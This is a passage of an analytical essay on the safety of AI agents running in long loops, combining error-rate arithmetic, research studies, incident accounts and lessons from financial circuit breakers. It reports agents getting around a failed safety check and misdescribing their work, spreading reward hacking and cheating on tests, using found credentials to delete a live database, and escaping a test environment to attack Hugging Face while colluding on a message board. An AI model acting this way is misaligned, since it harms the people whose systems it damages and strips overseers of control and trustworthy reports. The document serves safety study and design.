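It also depends on using the right value of e in the formula. The tests above measured failure rates on requests chosen to be harmful or difficult, and most steps in ordinary work present no such problem. If one step in a hundred does, and the agent fails on 5% of those, then e is 0.05% and a failure becomes more likely than not only by step 1,386. A test on a bare model is a poor source for either rate, because the scaffold can change how often the agent fails, as it did with GPT-5.2 and the chemistry requests, and the agent's own actions affect which problems it meets.

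#### Correlated errors

Suppose one run in ten is of a kind the agent misunderstands, with a 50% chance of failure at every step, and the other nine are completely safe. The average failure rate is still 5% per step, but the chance of at least one failure in a 14-step run is only about 10%. The average number of failures per run is still 0.7, because the bad runs average seven each. This clustering helps someone who runs one agent once, but not a company whose thousands of copies may all have their bad run on the same day.

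Errors can also cause further errors, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young noted about long exchanges. Suppose the failure rate is 5% per step until the first mistake and 20% afterward. The chance of at least one failure in 14 steps stays at 51%, because the rate rises only after the first failure. But the expected number of failures rises from 0.7 to about 1.3. The formula misses this increase because it treats a run with one failure the same as a run with six.

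#### Self-correction

If an agent fails at a rate of e per step and repairs a fraction c of its failures before they do harm, its rate of lasting failures is e(1 − c). The web and desktop agents that Duan and colleagues studied fixed 52% of their errors. That would reduce a 5% failure rate to 2.4%, and a lasting failure would become more likely than not by step 29 instead of step 14. The best model in Dokme and colleagues' tests recovered completely from only 16% of errors that had changed stored data, which would delay that point only to step 17. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential email, it would stay at step 14.

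The same agent therefore has a different failure curve for each kind of mistake, and a single safety score averages over them.

#### Guards that forget

Guards outside the model can also catch failures, but Wu and colleagues observe that the widely used ones check one run at a time and clear their record before the next. Suppose an agent works through unpaid bills every night and requests the same improper payment each time. The guard blocks it on Monday and treats Tuesday's request as new. If the guard has an independent 5% chance of missing the request each night, the payment will more likely than not go through within fourteen nights. A guard that kept a record of Monday's refusal could block the later requests automatically. Boeing's limit on MCAS had a similar weakness because it started afresh after every reset.

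## What language-model agents have done when left running

The failure rates in those formulas came from short tests. Other researchers have let agents run for many turns and recorded the outcomes. An early paper on this is Pan and colleagues' *Feedback loops with language models drive in-context reward hacking* (2024). Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by means its designers did not intend. It is "in-context" when text in the model's prompt causes it, without any change to the model's weights. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), which cites that paper, argues that learning from text in the prompt can lead honest models to reward hack.

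### Agents with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents built from six leading models without giving them a task. Each agent ran for ten cycles and was told it could do what it wanted. Its closing message in each cycle became a private note to itself in the next. Its only tools let it store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. Each model had three runs, for a total of 18.

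The runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent invented a project and worked through it. One agent built on OpenAI's o3 spent its ten cycles on an algorithm inspired by ants' scent trails. It wrote code for a test but could not run it, and found four bugs by reasoning through the program. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One Gemini agent wrongly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs of the two OpenAI models produced projects and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 had one run in each of the three patterns.

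No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session. This counts against the idea that a loop by itself makes a model seek power. But it is weak evidence about agents that are given work to do, because the agents in this study had no task they could fail, had no tools that could do damage, and ran for only ten cycles.

In a further test, Szeider asked each model to rate its own conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a human's), first with its own history in the prompt and then with another model's. Grok 4's average rating was 1.0 with its own history and 9.3 with Claude Sonnet 4's. The ratings are weak evidence about consciousness, but if the history in a prompt can change a model's description of itself this much, it may also change what the model does.

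### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

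No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear move, from an alert to a strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

In *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice*, the astronomer Hiranya Peiris (2026) uses these games to argue that safety rules judge each action separately and miss where the actions are leading. Peiris writes that "no move was by itself concerning", but Payne's figures do not support this. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. A nuclear strike is alarming whatever came before it, so a monitor that checked one move at a time would have flagged these strikes.

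The games are better evidence about how much a model's behaviour can depend on its circumstances. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look too timid, since it lost every such game against another model. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

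Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game, to simulate accidents, sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The models were playing assigned roles in a game about rivalry and may have treated it as fiction, so the percentages are a poor forecast of what they would do in a real crisis.

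### Seventy steps around a failed safety check

Peiris gives a better example, from an Anthropic safety report, of a course of action that gradually became dangerous. In early 2026, a developer at Anthropic asked the company's most capable model to move some code. An automated check that reviewed each of the model's commands then broke down, and the commands would not run without it.

Over roughly 70 steps, the model tried 25 ways around the block. It began by rephrasing the command, then tried scripts and obscure features of the system, and finally tried to leave code in the developer's personal settings that would also have worked in later sessions. When the developer asked what it was doing, the model replied that its new files were "blocked or benign", but one was a script for running any command without the check. After further questions, it admitted that it had been looking for ways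 around the block.

Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its task and had no hidden agenda. The episode closely resembles the imagined case of an agent that needs a download, is blocked by a firewall and ends up searching for a password. It began with harmless retries and ended with harmful steps, so a reviewer who saw each command in isolation would have objected late. A reviewer who saw the commands in sequence could have objected as soon as the model began trying to avoid the check.

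### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

The largest set of experiments concerns agents that read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by reporting the faulty test or submitting correct code that failed it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

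In most experiments the agents could also open a file showing their teammates' code. The scaffold usually labelled code that passed the tests as accepted and other code as rejected. The figures below come from several experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6-luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
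| An accepted cheat, plus a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, plus a teammate's warning | 20% |

The agents' weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout. Testing one agent at a time would have produced an estimated cheating rate of about 7%, far below the rate for a team whose record contains one accepted cheat.

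Vaid considers two explanations, which probably both contribute. Agents may treat the label as permission, which would explain why they copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. The record also gives them a working method they might not have found alone, which would explain why a third of the agents copied a cheat even though it had been rejected.

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In one experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it. The sentence described how the scaffold worked and did not lift the rule against cheating.

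#### Spread from neighbour to neighbour

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One agent in each network was a planted cheater, and no code carried a label. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

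A rise from 11% to 30% in three rounds means the share grew by an average factor of about 1.4 a round, which looks like a loop gain above 1. Copying may not explain the whole rise. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail the faulty test without cheating. The share also could not grow at this rate for long, because it cannot pass 100%.

The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved to a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The tendency to cheat again seems to have depended mostly on having the earlier conversation in the prompt.

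Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments used one model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show that cheating can spread very easily once it starts, but they don't measure how often it starts in ordinary work.

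### Two accidents without an attacker

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In April 2026, it gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing changes. According to a summary on bubbles.town, the agent's login credentials did not match, so it searched for others and found some in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created them for managing web addresses, but they could also be used to delete live data.

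An AI agent deleted a storage volume at PocketOS. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single call to the cloud provider erased the live database and the backups in nine seconds. The backups were lost because the provider kept them in the same volume as the database. The outage lasted 30 hours, and Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the company recovered its data two days later.

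When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it should have asked first. Such an explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. But it does show that the model could state the right rule when asked and still break it during a task. Similarly, the agents in *AgentHabit* said they would admit their mistakes but usually did not.

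The damage came from one action, not a build-up over many rounds, so loop gain does not explain it, and a limit on the number of actions would not have prevented it. It happened because the agent treated a mismatched login as an obstacle to get around, and because the credentials it found had such broad permissions. Crane blamed the provider as well as the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* likewise attributes much of the loss to how the provider handled backups.

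The other accident did involve a runaway loop. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, reported it in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and it made the headline of Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The details here come from a retelling, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026). A financial company had an agent that investigated discrepancies in its accounts, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour.

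The calls came at more than four a second, cost about $3.30 each, or $50,000 in total, and disrupted live transactions. Churchill, whose company runs its own fleet of agents, points out that no attacker was involved and that the agent was only trying to complete its task.

This is the closest match so far to Knight Capital's router. In both cases the software kept repeating a step that could not end the loop, and nothing outside the software stopped it in time. Power Peg had lost the count that should have stopped it, whereas the accounting agent received a failure message and tried again.

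### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems. Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report. METR staff members Wijk and Cotra and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Greenblatt, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

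The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart. Roughly 1,200 made contact anyway, including the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

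#### What the agents were trying to get

Wijk and colleagues think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of making their cheating look legitimate. Early commentary, including Newport's, assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but the investigation found that within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each code.

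OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online, but it also describes agents that continued the attack days after they had the right code. Because the version of the scorer OpenAI was using did not check their methods, the obstacle they were trying to get past when they broke into another company's systems did not exist, and their scores did not improve.

The agents misunderstood the scorer, much as the controllers in the accidents Leveson studied misunderstood the systems they controlled. Those controllers usually made their mistakes independently, but one misreading of a research paper reached hundreds of agents through the message board.

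#### Training for persistence

OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, describes the research model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". The training also covered collaboration among agents. OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and that some tried riskier strategies as they went on.

The training also rewarded some unwanted behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found agents increasingly searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. This is direct evidence for the concern that training on whole tasks encourages whatever steps happened to precede success, including unwanted ones.

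#### Tasks without a safe exit

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The commentator Simon Willison says the impossible tasks started all the trouble. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents had concluded that some tasks were impossible, and that this seems to have led them to cheat.

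Impossible tasks cannot fully explain why agents joined the message board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, more than 4,000 agents had a task that was never solved, and most of those agents never joined the board. Some agents had much smaller budgets than others and may have run out before they found the board.

An instruction about giving up might not have been enough either. Vaid's agents had a clear way to give up, and most still cheated once they saw a cheat accepted. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, perhaps because their training had rewarded finishing far more than stopping.

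#### Shared messages

The messages let agents continue work that others had begun and achieve things that the investigators thought none could have achieved alone. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents persuaded others to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

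Messages from other agents also weakened agents' restraint. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left. Some tried to stop others from transferring private data.

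OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. The agents had learned to cooperate but not to check who was entitled to give them instructions.

#### Early signs

The first warning came two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training on 8 May received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it required online files the agent could not reach. The agent kept looking for a way onto the internet but did not find one. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

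In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages and trying to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service they were using for messages, and the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. Some of these agents had been trained while the first board existed.

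OpenAI did not detect the later activity until 19 July, about a week after the agents broke into Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. As with Knight Capital's 97 unread emails, the information existed inside the company but did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the system.

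#### How reliable the accounts are

OpenAI had an interest in how people understood the incident. The outside investigators had only six days on its premises and could not run the research model themselves. They covered the period up to 13 July and did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

The investigators also relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the record of at least one action. All the fakes they found were small tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot. The main numbers are probably sound because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

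ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems.

### How the three views fare

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to be safe because their models understand what people mean and their plans are readable. The Hugging Face agents met both conditions. They wrote in plain English that the attack was outside their task, then carried on with it, so understanding an instruction did not make them follow it. Their readable plans offered no protection because overseers were not reading them, including the shared plans the agents kept on a message board they had made.

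The evidence gives more support to the argument that the remaining faults are engineering faults. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the scaffold and instructions that its customers use. A reduction that large without changing the model strongly supports careful design. It may still be too small for a test with tens of thousands of agents, since a single agent was enough to start the main message board. If, hypothetically, one agent in ten misbehaved with the old scaffold, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten in every 10,000.

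Newport's central claim, that the danger comes from combining a model with a loop, fits nearly all of this evidence. Vaid's agents, for example, went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating with no change to the model. Newport's comparison with the game of telephone fits less well, because most of the agents on the board ended up doing the same thing.

Both published accounts support Newport's later correction about independent loops and a model tuned towards cooperation. The correction changes the argument because agents that read one another's messages can pull each other in the same direction. Some garbling occurred, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that its original task had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. But the agents drifted together, towards whatever agents on the board were working on.

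Soares predicted that agents selected for finishing long tasks would keep finding new routes around obstacles. The never-solved tasks, the 25 attempts to avoid a failed safety check and the search for other credentials at PocketOS all match this prediction. The accounting agent matches it less well, because it retried pointlessly, as one would expect from an ordinary fault. Szeider's agents, which had no task, showed no sign of seeking power. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, so the incident does not show that persistence comes automatically with ability.

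This evidence gives little support to Soares's further claim that such systems will treat people who try to stop them as obstacles. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, whenever agents wrote about altering their records, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person. The attack on Hugging Face slowed on 12 July, partly because many agents' runs had ended.

The agents' goals were also less fixed than Soares suggests. An agent that only wanted to pass its own task would not have risked failing it to help the others. An overseer who assumed each agent was pursuing its own score would have predicted the cheating but not the cooperation.

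## Limits that halt a runaway loop

An overseer can limit how much an agent does without being able to predict its actions. This is the best argument for letting loops run unattended. Estimating the risk of a long run requires knowing the error rate, which nobody knows well. A limit reduces the damage without that estimate, whether the cause is a corrupted record, a misread request or a copied cheat.

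### A bound on the loss

A simple formula gives the most that a faulty loop can lose:

worst loss = action rate × loss per action × time to stop.

The rate and the loss per action are the highest the system can reach. The time runs from the first bad action until actions stop, so it includes the time taken to notice the fault and decide to respond.

Knight Capital's router lost $460 million in 45 minutes, making about 89,000 trades a minute and losing an average of $115 on each. At that rate, stopping the router after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million, and stopping it after one second would have limited it to about $170,000.

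The same calculation applies to the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill in under an hour. At that rate, a $500 spending cap would have stopped it after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds, if the software checked the cap before each call. If the software instead relied on a bill that the provider updated every ten minutes, the agent could have spent another $8,000 before anything stopped it.

The bound is useless if a single action can do unlimited damage, as one could at PocketOS. A spending cap also doesn't track other kinds of harm. The accounting agent disrupted live transactions as well, and a cap would have reduced that harm only by ending the run sooner.

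### Trading halts and price bands

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% rule applies.

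In Perrow's terms, a trading halt loosens the coupling. Programs cannot react to each other's trades during the pause, and people have time to find out why prices fell and decide whether to buy.

The history in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) shows that exchanges have found it hard to choose the threshold. The first halt came on 27 October 1997, after the Dow had fallen only 4.54%. It had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the Dow reached a second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the lowest threshold to 10%. In the flash crash of May 2010 the Dow fell about 9%, so the breaker did not trip, and the exchanges later lowered the threshold to 7%.

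The breaker next tripped in March 2020, four times in ten days, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group found that all 9,000-plus shares halted on time and that prices became steadier after trading resumed. Its members came from exchanges and its advisers from large trading firms, so they were judging a system they helped to run. They also could not know how prices would have moved on those days without a halt. One weakness was that CME, where the E-mini trades, halted its futures by hand after learning of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in total during those delays.

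Price bands do a similar job for single stocks. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) describes the system that American exchanges began to use in 2013. Software calculates a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades more than a set percentage above or below it. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses the stock for five minutes. The system would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture in 2010. However, the average moves with the market, so a band limits how fast a price can fall but not how far.

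Most stocks that reached the edge of their price band recovered within the 15 seconds, which suggests buyers had only briefly disappeared. The bands led to fewer pauses in large stocks than an earlier, cruder rule, but more in small ones. Moise and Flaherty found no overall fall in the number of trades exchanges had to cancel.

### Checks before an order leaves

A trading halt acts on the whole market after prices have moved, whereas the SEC's rule 15c3-5, from November 2010, requires each broker to stop bad orders before they reach an exchange. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires the broker's controls to reject any order that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep these financial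 controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer with a fast trading program cannot operate them.

The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. The SEC noted that Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, but nothing similar for the router. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. They collected in an account with a $2 million limit. If Knight had connected that limit to the router, trading would have stopped in about a second. Knight lost about seven cents per dollar of its final positions, so the loss on $2 million would have been roughly $140,000.

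Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Brokers still make similar mistakes. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists firms that set unreasonable thresholds and firms that rely on several separate controls without considering their combined effect. A company that runs 1,000 agents with a $500 daily cap on each has the second problem, because it could lose $500,000 in a day if they all make the same mistake.

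### Independent shutdown systems

Process plants keep the shutdown system separate from the system that runs the plant. The shutdown system has its own sensor, logic and valve or power switch, and acts only when a reading passes a limit. At Milford Haven, a separate level sensor could have cut power to the feed pumps even though the control system showed the outlet valve as open.

Such a system can also fail, so engineers specify its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when it is needed. The international standard IEC 61511 groups these probabilities into safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers systems that fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4, which covers probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

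Engineers work backwards from an acceptable accident rate. Suppose a vessel would overfill once in ten years without a shutdown system, and the owner will accept one overflow in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which is level 2.

A valve stuck open looks the same as a working one until somebody tries to close it, so engineers need to test it regularly. If hidden failures occur λ times a year and engineers test every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2, because a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. With one hidden failure every 50 years and a test every year, the probability is one in 100. Monthly tests reduce it to one in 1,200.

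A second valve helps less if a single cause can disable both. If the two valves fail independently and engineers test them yearly, both will be stuck about one time in 7,500. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as dirt in the pipe, that rises to about one in 900.

Companies could test an agent's cut-off by tripping it on purpose. American stock exchanges already rehearse market-wide halts four times a year. To be 95% confident that a cut-off fails less than one time in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Those tests would also have to resemble real emergencies, because a cut-off with a software bug can pass the same easy test every time and still fail under heavy load.

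### When limits failed or did harm

American share prices fell sharply when the market opened on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares and trade like a single share.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its shares, because traders buy whichever is cheaper. That morning many of the shares were not yet trading on their main exchange, partly because of safeguards against sell-offs. The New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Traders therefore had poor information about what the funds were worth. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the funds' halts to a surge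 in trading and a withdrawal of buyers and sellers. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says* adds that many investors had placed orders to sell at any price.

A bad measurement kept the market-wide breaker from tripping. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces a summary by SEC staff, explains that the official S&P 500 index used Friday's closing price for any stock that had not opened on its main exchange. The index therefore showed a fall of 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8% and the shares it held were down 8% at current prices. A breaker that used current prices might have halted the market that morning.

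China had a worse experience with the breaker it introduced at the start of January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when the index moved 7%. The index crossed both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed half an hour into the morning. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, says the regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

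Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets* quotes a spokesman for the regulator, who denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but said its "negative effect" outweighed its positive effect. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* also finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors who returned after the first halt knew that another small fall would prevent them from selling for the rest of the day. The American thresholds in 1997 were also close together, and the MWCB Working Group reports a view that this may have added to the selling.

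### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

Economists call this rush the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull prices towards it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models mathematically how it could arise, and Vereckey explains it in plain terms in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Investors who hold shares when trading stops cannot sell them if bad news arrives. Some therefore sell as the threshold gets close, and prices have to fall further to attract buyers willing to take that risk. The model was consistent with data on E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020, in which trading and volatility increased as the market neared a threshold.

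These data are not conclusive, because markets usually near a threshold after bad news, which would increase trading and volatility anyway. Studies of March 2020 found little sign of a rush. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade association, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group noted that on 16 March the index fell as much as 12.18% without reaching the next threshold at 13%. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after the market reopened, but the halts encouraged people to buy the hardest-hit stocks.

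The difference between China and the United States probably comes from how rare halts were in each market. The S&P 500 has fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962, whereas China's breaker tripped on two of its first four days. Hui Chen, who helped create the model, recommends setting thresholds based on how much a market normally moves. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) suggests that limits can also reinforce each other. In a small group of stocks, the pull of individual price ceilings increased up to sixfold as a market-wide halt became more likely.

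Agents might also react to an approaching limit. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in Payne's nuclear games when it faced a deadline. An agent told in its prompt that it has three steps left may rush an action it would otherwise have checked.

### Caps, permissions and undo for agents

Developers can cap an agent's steps or spending to limit how long it runs, and narrow its permissions to limit the damage each action can do. If the credentials that PocketOS's agent found had worked only for their intended purpose, the agent could not have used them to delete the database. Caps should leave an agent enough steps and budget to finish or undo a half-done job.

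However, permissions do not keep an agent to its task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

Making actions reversible reduces the loss from each mistake. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People rarely report minor accidents, so these figures probably overstate how bad a typical accident is.

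Zhong and colleagues then built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed and lets it return to an earlier state. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents thought the changes fit their goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less.

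This is a much better record than in Dokme and colleagues' tests. The tasks were different, but the file system probably also helped by making the damage visible. Undo has limits too, because nobody can take back a leaked password.

### How much people can approve

The usual safeguard for irreversible actions is to ask a person first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this safeguard with 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request.

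People asked to approve each action separately let through about 40% of the excessive ones, and an automatic reviewer let through about 46%. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They let through 60%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes, so 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead had a person's approval. They had only 18 actions to consider, so fatigue was probably not the main reason. The consequences were imaginary, and people may take more care with their own money.

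Reviewers also tire during longer work. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when short of time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to judge the agent's steps while doing their own work. Even an attentive reviewer may lack the necessary information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that this information may not be in the action itself. For example, a payment to a supplier looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent made the same payment an hour earlier.

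*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to approve every action can be less safe than asking about only a few. Someone with half an hour a day to review requests can spend three minutes on each of ten, but only three seconds on each of 600.

People also cannot approve actions as fast as an agent can take them. At ten seconds per approval, the accounting agent's 15,000 calls would have taken a person almost 42 hours. People can still set limits, review the few actions that nobody can undo, and interrupt a run that looks wrong. Some evidence suggests that users move towards this kind of oversight on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

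### An allowed way to give up

Agents also need a permitted way to stop without finishing. Without one, an agent given an impossible task can only keep trying until it reaches a cap. Vaid's experiments showed that this option alone is not enough.

Scoring also affects whether an agent stops. If giving up and failing both score 0, an agent loses nothing by trying anything at all. If honestly reporting that it is giving up scores 0.2 and success scores 1, the agent does better to report whenever its chance of success is below 20%. This works only if the scorer catches cheats, because a successful cheat would still score 1.

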